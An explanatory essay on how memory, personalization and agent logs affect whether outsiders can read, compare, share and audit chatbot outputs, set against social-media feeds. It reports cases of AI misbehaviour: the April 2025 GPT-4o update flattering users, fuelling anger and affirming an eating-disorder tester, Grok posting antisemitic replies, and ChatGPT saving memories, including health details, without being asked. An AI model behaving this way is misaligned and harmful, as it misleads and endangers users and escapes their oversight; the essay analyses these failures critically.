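# Memory, Personalization, Agent Runs and the Legibility of Chatbot Outputs

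## What it means for a chatbot's output to be legible

A chatbot is a program that answers requests in ordinary language. The best-known ones, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, use large language models, which are neural networks that developers train on enormous collections of text to predict what comes next. The answer is usually text, which the user can read, check, copy and show to others. A chatbot is legible to the degree that people outside the company that developed it can tell from its outputs how it behaves. Users, journalists, researchers and regulators need this legibility to notice faults and press for fixes.

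Three features of current products affect legibility because they change how the text on the screen is produced. Many chatbots have persistent memory, which carries information about a user from one conversation into later ones. They also personalize answers automatically, adapting them to the user in ways the current message doesn't ask for. And they increasingly work as agents, carrying out long tasks with little supervision and leaving an ordered record of reasoning, tool calls, results and actions, which researchers call an agent run or trajectory.

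### How a chatbot assembles an answer

The user's question is often a small part of what the model reads. Before each reply, the chatbot's software puts together a longer text known as the context. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide for programmers, defines context as the set of tokens included when the model generates output, a token being a word or a piece of one. The order varies between products, but the assembly goes roughly like this:

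1. The company that runs the model supplies a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user does not normally see.
2. If another firm has built its own product on the model (a pharmacy's help desk, say), that firm adds instructions too. The software also lists the tools the model may use, such as web search.
3. The software inserts stored information about the user, if the product has a memory and the user has left it on.
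4. It may fetch files, web pages or database entries that seem relevant and paste in passages from them.
5. It adds the earlier turns of the conversation, whole or in summary.
6. The user's new message goes in.

The hidden parts can shape an answer in specific ways. Simon Willison, a programmer who keeps a public archive of the system prompts that Anthropic releases, examined the one for Claude Fable 5.1 in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026). Besides the rule about lyrics, he found an instruction to keep disclaimers and caveats short. Someone who asks that chatbot about a medicine may get fewer warnings because of an instruction they have never seen.

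According to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public statement of how its models should behave, users typically see their own messages, the replies and sometimes the messages to and from tools, and may not know that anything else is there. When a long ChatGPT conversation exceeds what the model can process, the software cuts parts of it, with a preference for keeping the newest and most relevant material, and the user may not know which parts remain. Some models also write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. OpenAI withholds this reasoning from users, except potentially in summary, partly for competitive reasons and partly because it may contain material that breaks the company's rules.

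Once the context is complete, the model calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply ends. This picking, called sampling, is partly random, so the same context can produce replies with different wording. A setting called temperature controls how random it is. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so in theory the reply never varies.

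A language model can give different replies to the same request, even at temperature 0. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes sending the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open model a thousand times at that setting and getting 80 different texts. The most common one appeared only 78 times, so two replies chosen at random would match word for word less than one time in twelve. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

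The replies differed because servers process many people's requests together in batches, and the size of a batch depends on how busy the server is. Computers round numbers as they add them, so (a + b) + c can differ very slightly from a + (b + c), and a different batch size changes the order of the additions. When two tokens are almost equally likely, the rounding can change which one is chosen, and every later token depends on the ones before it. When the researchers fixed the order of the additions, all thousand replies came out the same. The fix makes the software slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, a job that took 26 seconds with ordinary software took 42 with the faster of their two versions.

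The first split in this experiment was harmless because Queens is in New York City, but not every split will be. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a paper from the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, traces the same kind of variation to batch size and to the number and version of the processors. It finds the problem especially pronounced in models that reason at length, where a tiny rounding difference early on can change the reasoning that follows and whether the final answer is right. So a difference between two answers is weak evidence on its own that the chatbot treated two people differently.

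### Ways of adapting an answer to a user

Apart from chance, a chatbot's answers differ between people because it has different information about them. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) express this as a probability in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*. An ordinary language model generates each word wₜ with probability p(wₜ | w₍<ₜ₎), where w₍<ₜ₎ is all the text so far. In a personalized model, the probability also depends on the user, Uᵢ, and becomes p(wₜ | w₍<ₜ₎, Uᵢ). The model can therefore assign different probabilities to every word of its reply when two people type the same words.

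The information can reach the answer by several routes. Sampson and Bogen (2025), in *It’s (Getting) Personal*, a brief from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US policy organisation, group them under four headings:

- Context: details the user types, earlier turns of the same conversation, and preferences the user has written into a settings box, which the software attaches to each request.
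- Long-term memory: saved chats, summaries, extracted facts, linked documents or a profile of the user's behaviour, which the system can draw on in later conversations.
- Account settings: age, language, location or access rights, which filter or steer what the user gets.
- Changes to the model's weights: further training on chosen examples, which alters the network's internal numbers. Developers mostly do this for organisations or groups of users, though training on one person's history is conceivable.

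A detail typed into the current message raises no problem of legibility, since the user knows it is there. Legibility becomes a problem when the system adds material that the user didn't request. Sometimes Uᵢ is just more text inside w₍<ₜ₎, and anyone with a copy of the full context could read it. A behavioural profile is harder to inspect. Sampson and Bogen explain that another AI model may compress a person's habits into a long string of numbers, and it can then be difficult to determine which characteristics it has captured, let alone show them to the user. Changes to the model's weights do not appear in the context.

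### The four parts of legibility

Legibility has four parts, and a system can have some without the others. Suppose two neighbours, Ana and Ben, ask the same chatbot whether they can take ibuprofen with their blood pressure tablets. Ana reads that she should avoid it and speak to a pharmacist, while Ben reads that a few days' use is probably fine.

An output is *readable* if a person can understand and judge it without special tools. Both replies are readable because Ana and Ben know what the words mean and can compare them with the leaflet in the box.

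Outputs are *comparable* if two people who ask the same thing can tell whether the system treated them alike. Ana and Ben can put their phones side by side and see that their replies differ, but they can't tell why. The difference may be due to random sampling. It may reflect a kidney complaint that Ana mentioned in the spring, in which case the chatbot was right to be cautious. Or the model may have guessed from her phrasing that she is old. Asking several more times would help them check the first explanation but would not help them distinguish the other two. A setting that neither of them has thought about could also matter. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* for August 2026, Claude's memory is on by default for individual plans but leaves out topics such as health unless the user chooses to include them.

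To be *shareable*, an output must come with enough of its context for others to judge it. Ana sends a screenshot to her sister, who is a nurse. Her sister sees the question and the reply but not the kidney complaint, so she may reasonably conclude that the chatbot is too cautious, when its caution was right for Ana.

A system is *auditable* if an investigator can check its behaviour across many outputs and trace a fault to its cause. If a medicines regulator heard that the chatbot sometimes leaves out a serious warning, it would first need answers given to many kinds of user, to learn how often this happens and to whom. It would then need to find the cause. An instruction to keep caveats short, an outdated web page, a false entry in the chatbot's memory of a user and a gap in the model's own knowledge could all produce the same omission, and each needs a different fix. Ana's screenshot could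 usefully alert the regulator to the problem, but the regulator could not work out from it which of the four causes to look for.

### Interpretability, explanations and documentation

Several related ideas are also called transparency, and people can easily mistake progress on one of them for progress on legibility.

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside the network. *Inside the Black Box* (Weaver, 2025) describes a Harvard project that began when the computer scientist Fernanda Viégas asked ChatGPT, in Portuguese, what to wear to a formal work event. It recommended a suit and addressed her as a man. When she suggested a dress, it switched to feminine forms. Viégas and her colleague Martin Wattenberg wondered what else such a system was inferring about its users. Their laboratory built TalkTuner, a dashboard for Meta's open LLaMA model that shows the model's internal estimates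 of a user's age, gender, class and other traits and lets the user change them. Wattenberg says the same system "gives diametrically opposed answers depending solely on who the user is".

The chatbot's first guess was legible to Viégas without a dashboard because Portuguese grammar happened to reveal it. In English, the same assumption might have gone unnoticed, and finding it would have required either comparing many answers or examining the network's internals. Outsiders can examine the internals of open models like LLaMA, but generally not those of the leading commercial models. An investigator who compares answers could establish that a chatbot gives older people worse advice without knowing which part of the network is responsible.

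Explainability concerns the reasons for one particular output. The obvious way to learn them is to ask the chatbot. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, dated 29 October 2026, announced a new version of the company's rules for its models. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, reports in the German trade press that the new version requires models to answer questions about their use of context fully and correctly. It also says that users should never have to wonder whether they would have received a better answer without personalization. Such answers would help Ana a good deal if they were reliable, but the model generates its account of an output in the same way as the output itself, and Ana has no independent record to check it against. Participants at a Harvard workshop on interpretability, which Weaver also describes, asked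 how anyone can tell explanation from performance.

Finally, published documentation sets out what a developer intends. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) uses "legible" in this sense, to describe rules that the public can read and dispute. It argues reasonably that a clear public target helps people tell whether an odd behaviour is a bug or a deliberate choice. It also acknowledges that the Spec "describes the model, not the entire product", since the product also includes custom instructions and memory, and that the company's models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

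System prompts are a closer guide to a chatbot's actual behaviour than statements of principle, but not all of them are public. OpenAI does not publish its own, according to *OpenAI Policies & Instructions*, a guidance page from the University of California, San Francisco. Anthropic's *System prompts* gives one version of the core prompt for each current model. That version applies in some chats with web search off, and other chats use versions that the company does not release. When Willison asked Claude about a rule missing from the published text, it replied that further instructions, including some on memory and web search, are added to the prompt depending on which features are on. Claude's answer alone is weak evidence, for the reason just given, but Anthropic's page confirms that unpublished versions exist.

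### Two hard cases

Ana once asked the chatbot about her father's kidney disease, and the system stored the illness as hers. Months later, it advises her against ibuprofen in two clear, courteous sentences. She can check what the reply says about kidneys and ibuprofen, but unless it mentions the illness, she can't tell from the reply that the system has confused her with her father. Her sister and Ben are even less able to tell, since they can't look at her memory settings. OpenAI's new rules address this kind of error. According to Cornelißen, they require the model to keep what a user said separate from what it inferred. Only the developer, or Ana if she thinks to look, could find out whether it did so here. Good prose therefore does little for the other three parts, and may even do harm because it gives no hint that anything is missing.

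A complete agent log can have the opposite problem of being too long to read. Anthropic describes systems in which a lead agent hands out work to sub-agents. Each sub-agent may use tens of thousands of tokens or more, and often returns a summary of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. If ten sub-agents use 50,000 tokens each, the log holds half a million tokens, or about 375,000 words at the usual rough rate of three words to four tokens. Someone reading 250 words a minute would need 25 hours to read it, while the lead agent would work from summaries amounting to at most 4 per cent of the total. Anthropic's figures date from the period of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it has since replaced several times, and logs from longer runs would take even more time to read.

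Nothing in such a log is secret, and a person could understand most of its lines individually. It still fails the test of readability, because nobody can judge the whole log without special tools such as search software or another AI model. It may do well on auditability if it is complete in the sense an investigator needs. Agents that run out of context space summarize their own history and continue from the summary. A log that lists every action but omits those summaries would show what the agent did at each step but not the information it had at the time.

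## Why readable answers might make chatbots easier to correct than feeds

Social media feeds and chatbots both show people readable text. But people can often spot a chatbot's fault in a single answer, while a feed's faults tend to lie in how it selects and orders many posts. This is a reason to expect people to notice and correct a chatbot's faults sooner.

Suppose a chatbot starts telling parents that aspirin is suitable for a child with flu. That is dangerous advice, and a parent who reads the leaflet in the packet can see that it is wrong. Friends who ask the same question get the same advice, so nobody can dismiss the complaint as a fluke. The parent posts the whole conversation online, where a journalist sees it. The developer then finds the cause and corrects the model, and the bad advice stops for everybody. Four premises have to hold for events to run this way:

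1. A lay person can judge a single answer.
2. Other people who ask the same thing get much the same answer, so they can reproduce a complaint.
3. A user can pass an answer on together with its context.
4. The developer can trace the fault and fix it for everyone.

The conclusion is that people notice and correct faults in chatbots sooner than faults in feeds. The premises roughly match the four parts of legibility, except that premise 4 relies on the developer to do the tracing, whereas auditability would let an outside investigator do it. Because the conclusion is a comparison, the premises only need to be clearly more true of chatbots than of feeds. The following sections test premises 1 to 4 against products that remember their users, personalize their answers and act as agents.

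### How a feed ranks posts

A recommender feed starts with far more posts than anyone could read. Arvind Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) describes the usual procedure. A fast first step cuts the candidates to a few hundred. A trained model then estimates how likely the user is to respond to each post in various ways, mainly from how similar users responded to similar posts. The software combines each post's estimates into a score, sorts the posts by score and adjusts the result, for instance so that one author doesn't fill the screen. What the user does next becomes data for later rankings.

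The score is usually a weighted sum:

score = Σ wₖ × P(k)

Here P(k) is the predicted probability that the user will take action k, such as liking the post or commenting on it, and wₖ is the weight the company gives that action. The social network X (2026) publishes this formula for its "For You" feed, with 15 predicted actions. Blocking an author and reporting a post have negative weights.

The choice of weights can reverse the order of two posts. The formula that Facebook adopted in 2018 gave a like 1 point and a substantial comment 30, according to internal documents described by the CNN reporter Rachel Metz in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. Suppose a user has a 20 per cent chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 1 per cent chance of writing a substantial comment on it. The photo scores 0.20 + 30 × 0.01 = 0.50. The user has a 5 per cent chance of liking another friend's angry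 paragraph about immigration and a 4 per cent chance of writing a substantial comment on it. The paragraph scores 0.05 + 30 × 0.04 = 1.25, so it ranks above the photo even though the user is four times as likely to like the photo.

The angry post may be accurate, and the friend has every right to publish it. Any harm comes from the proportion of such posts across millions of feeds. A user can't judge that from one post, or even from one whole feed, without knowing what the software left out.

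*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) measured a pattern of this kind on Twitter (now X) by comparing tweets from the engagement-based feed with tweets in reverse chronological order. The engagement-based tweets were more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24 standard deviations on each measure. If the scores follow a bell curve, that difference would move a median tweet to about the 59th percentile. Users rated the engagement-based tweets slightly higher overall but the political ones lower. Nobody could have discovered these differences by reading one tweet or scrolling through one feed.

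Users have even more trouble seeing what a feed suppresses. In a simulation by Narayanan, making each user 20 per cent less likely to notice a post cut its reach tenfold, while a 10 per cent reduction made almost no difference. The poster's followers would have little reason to suspect anything, because the post still appears in their feeds and most posts reach few people anyway. Comparing feeds with a friend also reveals very little, because each user sees a different selection, a condition some scholars call epistemic fragmentation.

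Users sometimes notice a pattern in recommendations. Many Netflix customers complained that the service seemed to choose film thumbnails by race, showing Black viewers a picture of two minor Black characters. Netflix replied that it does not ask about race, but Narayanan points out that software can infer something close to race from viewing history alone. In 2022 an outcry from users forced Instagram to reverse some changes to its app. A feed company can evidently act fast when a fault is visible and many people dislike it.

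### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

In April 2025, ChatGPT's default model was GPT-4o, and 500 million people used the product each week. OpenAI released an update to the model on 24 and 25 April. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the longer of OpenAI's two accounts, says that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

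OpenAI had expected the effects to be subtle, so it made no special announcement, and its release notes gave little detail. People discovered the change by reading ChatGPT's answers. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread complaints, including about replies that supported delusions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts how one tester pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations about hunger, which ChatGPT supplied. This is good evidence for premise 2, because the tester exposed the fault with an invented request and did not need any particular history with the chatbot.

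By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days.

The company traced the fault to training. In one stage, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and the software adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. It adds that users' stored memories made the flattery worse in some cases, though it has no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI's shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes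 the mistake to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

The update had been through several kinds of test before release:

- Automated evaluations of behaviour generally looked good, but none of those that OpenAI required before a launch measured sycophancy.
- Safety evaluations mostly looked for direct harm by malicious users.
- In an A/B test, which gives a new version to some users and compares them with the rest, the small group with the new model seemed to like it.
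- Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", and the company released it anyway because the other results were positive.

OpenAI afterwards promised to add sycophancy to its pre-release tests, to allow behaviour problems to block a launch even when the metrics are good, and to announce even small updates.

The A/B test casts some doubt on premise 1, because its users could read every word of the answers and still reacted more favourably to the flattering model. Someone who hears that their business plan is brilliant may see no reason to complain. Users did complain once the model reached everyone, but a sceptical reader of someone else's conversation is probably a better judge of flattery than the person receiving it. The case also supports only part of premise 4. OpenAI could fix the fault for everyone by restoring an old version, but it did not yet know the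 cause, and its explanation on 2 May was still an "early assessment".

### xAI's response to Grok's public posts

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to people on X when they mention its account. In July 2025 it began posting antisemitic remarks and calling itself "MechaHitler". This started at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, according to an xAI statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). An update to the software around the chatbot had mistakenly restored old instructions. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily turned off the account's replies.

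xAI published its explanation by 12 July. According to the passage that Willison (2025) reproduced, staff noticed the posts on the morning of 8 July and looked for the cause by ablation, which means removing parts of a system and checking whether the behaviour changes. They blamed three instructions. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and a third to reply like a human and keep things engaging. The combination led Grok to echo hateful posts in the same thread when it should have refused or answered responsibly. xAI removed the old code, reorganized the system and published the new system prompt.

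This fault was unusually easy to share because Grok replied in public threads, where readers could see both its replies and the posts that prompted them. Only the instructions were hidden. Most chatbot conversations are private unless a user shares them, so the Grok case provides little evidence about whether premise 3 holds for those.

Musk's own comments complicate xAI's apparently precise tracing of the posts. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that xAI blamed the prompt and not the underlying model. But in a 12 July post reproduced in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025), Musk wrote that he had spent hours on the system prompt and that "too much garbage" was coming from the foundation model. Both explanations could be partly right, since instructions can bring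 out a tendency that the model already has. Removing the instructions would then stop the posts but leave the tendency in place.

### Facebook's 2018 ranking change

GPT-4o's training rewarded replies that users gave a thumbs-up, and Grok had instructions to write engaging replies. Facebook's 2018 ranking change is a useful comparison because it also aimed at users' immediate responses.

In 2017, Facebook's users were commenting, liking and resharing less, and the company feared that they might eventually leave. On 11 January 2018 it announced a new ranking built around what it called "meaningful social interactions". In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018), then head of the News Feed, wrote that Facebook would predict which posts people might want to discuss with their friends and show those higher. Metz reports that staff had chosen the ranking's weights in little more than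 a month. Staff asked over 69,000 people in five countries which feedback they found meaningful, and ran three tests on subsets of users before launch.

Warnings came within the year. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal investigation based on internal documents, report that many users said in Facebook's surveys in the summer of 2018 that their feeds had got worse. That autumn Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the most divisive material was doing best. A BuzzFeed list of things that white people say had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race, while news videos and articles on self-care struggled. Peretti had a commercial interest in the ranking, but Facebook's own staff reached similar conclusions. A memo from November 2018 linked negative comments to more clicks, for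 BuzzFeed and well beyond it. By April 2019 one Polish political party had told Facebook's researchers that the change had led it to raise the share of its posts that were negative from 50 to 80 per cent.

The fixes took much longer. In spring 2020 Facebook reduced a boost for posts likely to spread through long chains of resharing, but only for civic and health content, apart from a few countries. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, did not want to extend the fix if that would reduce engagement, according to an internal memo from April 2020. In September 2020 staff announced a plan to make the "angry" reaction worth zero points. In August 2021 the company said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. The public learned of the internal warnings in September and October 2021, through documents that the whistleblower Frances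 Haugen disclosed. Facebook responded that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before it existed, and that its formula had always counted likes, comments and shares.

OpenAI corrected its fault in about five days and xAI in 16 hours, while Facebook took more than two years after its change to make a first partial fix. Legibility can explain only part of the difference, because Facebook's researchers had good evidence within about a year, and much of the later delay reflects a choice to protect engagement. Readable faults may still matter because they create outside pressure. OpenAI also had figures suggesting that users liked its new model, but withdrew it amid public complaints. Peretti could see how BuzzFeed's own posts performed, but an ordinary Facebook user had no way to show that a weight of 30 on comments was making their feed angrier.

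The cases differ in other ways too. Almost everyone agrees that a chatbot should not praise Hitler, but people disagree about how negative political posts should be. Three well-known cases also can't show how quickly companies generally correct faults.

### Objections

Both chatbot faults got past the companies' internal controls and reached the public. That is consistent with the argument, which is that readable answers help people notice and correct faults sooner after release, not that they prevent them. Users quickly noticed the fault that OpenAI had not caught in testing. Faults that nobody has reported pose a harder objection. The April update was conspicuous because its flattery was extreme and reached users everywhere within two days. If a model half as flattering had been introduced over six months, users might have thought it was just friendly, and it would not appear in any list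 of successful corrections.

Slow effects on a whole population pose a deeper problem. A chatbot might lean slightly towards advising people to cut off contact when they describe a quarrel. The advice could be sensible in each case, yet over a hundred million conversations it might end many friendships, and no screenshot of a single conversation would show the pattern. A/B tests can miss such effects too because, as Narayanan explains, they rely on each user's behaviour being independent of everyone else's. If a new ranking formula damages politics, the comparison group lives with the damage too, so the two groups look alike.

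Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) take this worry much further in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small steps, even if each AI system did what its designers intended. The psychologists Brady and Finkel, writing in the Miami Herald, also warn against seeing chatbots as an antidote to social media, because the pattern emerging in the AI industry reminds them of how feeds developed.

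Readable answers make chatbots easier to correct mainly when a single answer shows the fault, as with dangerous advice about aspirin or a racist post. They do little to expose a slight bias across millions of reasonable answers. Detecting that bias requires measurements across many users, for both chatbots and feeds.

One could also argue that premise 4 favours feeds, because a ranking formula is much simpler than a language model and its makers may find faults in it more easily. Narayanan calls social media algorithms "simple to understand", since the main facts are what companies train them to predict and from what data. Jonathan Stray, in *Show me the algorithm*, likewise finds little exotic in the methods that YouTube and Facebook have published. A Facebook engineer who wondered why posts that start arguments were doing well could see in a short table that a comment counted for thirty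 likes. A language model has no such table, and although OpenAI knew which changes it had made to GPT-4o, after a week it could still say only that each of them "may have played a part".

This is a real advantage for the makers of feeds, but they can know the formula without knowing its effects. Narayanan thinks engineers have very little control over those effects. In 2020, after linking viral posts to misinformation, Facebook cut the weight of a reshare from 30 to 1.5 but left the weight for comments high. Narayanan suspects that this further favored posts that provoke arguments, so the fix may have backfired, as the original change did. A participant in a workshop that Stray ran called YouTube, and probably Facebook, "far too vast for any one person to understand". xAI could remove an instruction it suspected and look at the new replies, but Facebook could not rerun a year of Polish politics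 with a different weight on comments.

A simple ranking system also does little for outsiders unless the company shares what it knows, and feeds are becoming less simple. *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong* (2025), a critique of recommender research, faults much of the field for putting large language models at the core of its systems. X says it has removed every hand-designed feature from its ranking and now relies on a network adapted from Grok. It has published code for the feed, but Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* questions whether this makes the feed easier to understand, partly because the Grok model's role in ranking posts remains unclear. X's engineers can still read the weights in the final sum, but the probabilities those weights multiply now come from the same kind of network that writes a chatbot's answers.

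## Persistent memory: what shapes an answer and how much of it can be seen

People found the GPT-4o and Grok faults quickly because strangers could reproduce them or see them in public threads. Persistent memory makes such faults harder to find because it adds text to the context that the user did not type and may have forgotten. This challenges premise 3, that a user can pass an answer on with its context, and premise 4, that the developer can trace a fault and fix it for everyone.

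Memory adds text to the prompt, so a stranger who copies the user's question word for word sends the model a different prompt. The added text can do harm even when every statement in it is true. *PersistBench* (2026) tests how language models use long-term memories and looks for two such faults: cross-domain leakage, in which a memory from one part of someone's life affects an answer about another, and sycophancy caused by the memories.

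### ChatGPT's three memory designs

OpenAI has redesigned ChatGPT's memory twice since launching the feature in April 2024. *Dreaming*, OpenAI's June 2026 announcement of the current version, describes all three designs.

| Design | What it stores | When it writes | What the user can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved memories (April 2024) | A list of separate facts and preferences | During a conversation | The whole list |
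| Saved memories plus the first "dreaming" (April 2025) | The list, and material drawn from past chats | During a conversation for the list, in the background for the rest | The list, but only an on-off switch for chat history |
| Rebuilt "dreaming" (June 2026) | A broad picture of the user that the software keeps revising | In the background | A summary, which the user can correct |

In the first design, a user could write "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July" and then find the entry in a searchable list. OpenAI admits this could feel like talking to someone who had taken a few notes and forgotten everything else. Entries also went stale. A note about a trip, for example, stayed on the list after the trip was over. But the list was easy to inspect, so someone who got an odd answer could read every entry and copy a suspicious one into a complaint.

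The second design added what OpenAI calls dreaming, a background process that goes through many past conversations and, without being asked, works out what may be useful in later ones. Users got a partial view of its effects in January 2026, when ChatGPT began showing Plus and Pro subscribers which past chats it had used to answer a question, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. In May, the company extended these source lists to all its consumer plans and added saved memories and custom instructions to the lists.

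The third design makes dreaming the main system. OpenAI began releasing it on 4 June 2026, first to Plus and Pro subscribers in the United States. Once a trip is over, the software rewrites "You're going to Singapore in July" as "You went to Singapore in July 2026". This fixes errors like the one in an OpenAI example, where a stale memory leads ChatGPT to suggest all-night restaurants in Singapore to a user who is back home in California and wants a takeaway that is still open. But rewriting also means that the text behind an answer given in June may no longer exist in August. Users can go back to the old list of saved memories, which on some plans has a version history. OpenAI's help page mentions no such history for the new summary.

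Some answers don't depend on memory. In April 2026 OpenAI introduced quick answers for common factual questions, such as which team has won the most Super Bowls, and these don't use past chats or memories. Two people who ask such a question are in much the same position as before ChatGPT had a memory.

### What the summary, the source list and the shared link leave out

OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the current help page, is frank about how much users can't see:

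- The memory summary is a high-level view. It may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary or drawn from sources that ChatGPT does not display individually.
- The list of sources under a reply may not show every factor that shaped it.
- When a user shares a conversation through a link, the link leaves out the memory sources.
- Turning memory off does not stop ChatGPT from using some context for safety and security in rare, high-risk situations.

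The summary gives a user a rough idea of what ChatGPT might draw on, but unlike the source list, it does not cover what ChatGPT drew on for a particular reply. The two can differ widely. *Causal Memory Policy* (2026), a paper on memory in AI agents, reports that the system it studied never retrieved 54 per cent of the memories it needed to answer the questions in LongMemEval, a standard test of long-term memory. That system was not ChatGPT, whose figure could be much better or worse, but the result is a reason not to assume that a stored fact has affected an answer.

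The source list comes closer to what a complainant needs, but memory can also affect an answer indirectly. ChatGPT may use what it remembers to write a web search, for instance by adding a user's diet to a search for restaurants. Two people who type the same request may then get answers based on different web pages. Someone comparing the answers would see different restaurants but might never learn that the searches had differed.

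Leaving memory sources out of shared links makes sense because the sources can include past chats, files and emails. Someone who shares a recipe should not accidentally publish a message from their doctor too. Users can still copy the relevant sources into a post by hand, but they can copy only what ChatGPT lists, and they have to decide how much private information to reveal when complaining about a chatbot. Premise 3 therefore holds only in a weaker form, because passing on the context now takes effort and means giving up some privacy.

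The loss is smaller when the answer itself mentions what ChatGPT has remembered. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user asks what to buy for automatic flash control in underwater photography. ChatGPT gives a general shopping list without memory, but with memory it first names the user's camera, housing and two flash units, then recommends a particular trigger. A stranger who read that answer through a shared link could add the same equipment to the question and check the advice. Other personalized answers may not mention what was remembered, especially if the user has chosen "Don't mention this again", a control that reduces future references to a piece of information without deleting the source. The help page does not explain whether the information could still influence a reply that never refers to it.

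*Causal Memory Policy* cites a 2026 study by Chen and colleagues in which most users of ChatGPT's memory found that what it had retained did not match their expectations. They also wanted to see and control more of what it kept.

### A study of 2,050 saved memories

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence about what ChatGPT stores. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, lets people obtain a copy of the personal data that a company holds about them, so the researchers could get the data from users instead of from OpenAI. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) describes how 300 people requested their ChatGPT data under this law and donated it between July 2025 and January 2026. Dash and colleagues examined the data of 80 donors, mostly from Europe and the United States, who had each had at least 100 conversations with ChatGPT.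 Of these, 65 had saved memories, 2,050 in all. The files recorded every message that ChatGPT had sent to its memory tool, so the researchers could trace each entry to the user's message just before it.

ChatGPT had created 96 per cent of the entries without a detected request. The researchers searched users' messages for phrases such as "remember", "save" and "add to memory", and linked only 84 entries to them. The phrases they list are in English, but 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in other languages, so the search may have missed some requests. It would have to have missed a great many to change the conclusion that ChatGPT created most of the entries without being asked.

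About 28 per cent of the entries contained personal data as the GDPR defines it, and 7 per cent fell into the law's special categories, which include health. ChatGPT had stored health information about 35 per cent of participants, although OpenAI's documentation said the company had trained the system not to remember sensitive details unless asked. These percentages are approximate because the researchers used GPT-4o to label the entries, and its labels matched those of human annotators 74 per cent of the time on a sample of 100.

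The researchers also found psychological information in 52 per cent of the entries. Most of these recorded a wish or a goal, while others described emotions, intentions or beliefs. One entry recorded a user's fear of failure, especially over big career decisions. If that person asked whether to accept a job offer, the entry might make ChatGPT's advice gentler or more cautious. A friend who asked about the same offer could not tell why the answer they got was more encouraging.

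The study's fourth figure, that 84 per cent of memories are "directly grounded" in what users said, is weaker evidence of accuracy than it sounds, because it measures how much of an entry's wording appears in the user's history. Ana's false memory from the earlier example would score well, since "the user has kidney disease" shares most of its words with "my father has kidney disease". The history also included earlier memories, so a mistake in one could count as support for a later entry. When the researchers compared entries only with the message that had triggered them, the overlap fell to 47 per cent.

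A second test addressed meaning. GPT-4o judged that users had stated 77 per cent of the memories directly or in other words, and that another 14 per cent followed logically from what they had said. It found weak or no support for the remaining 9 per cent. For example, one participant had asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT had recorded that the user likes Nirvana. Some of these entries may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o could not see. Taken at face value, the 9 per cent amounts to about 185 of the 2,050 entries, or nearly three for each person who had any.

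All this evidence predates the June 2026 system. It also covers only the saved list, not whatever the first version of dreaming had gathered from April 2025 onwards. The study would be harder to repeat on the newer design. Dash and colleagues could check an entry because a single message had triggered it, but a statement pieced together from many conversations may have no single origin.

### How Claude and Gemini compare

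*FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) tested five assistants in June and July 2026 to compare what they store with what they show. The researchers invented two people and gave each of them 83 personal details, unusual enough that a model was unlikely to guess them. They worked the details into ordinary conversations on free accounts, without asking the assistants to remember anything. Then they deleted the chats, left memory on and looked for the details in three ways. They read the memory page if there was one, asked general questions such as "What do you remember about me?", and asked about each detail separately. The table gives the results for the three best-known assistants.

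| Assistant | Details on the memory page | Details given in reply to a general question | Details found by any of the three methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 33 | 26 | 67 |
| Claude | 21 | 5 | 26 |
| Gemini | 0 | 14 | 28 |

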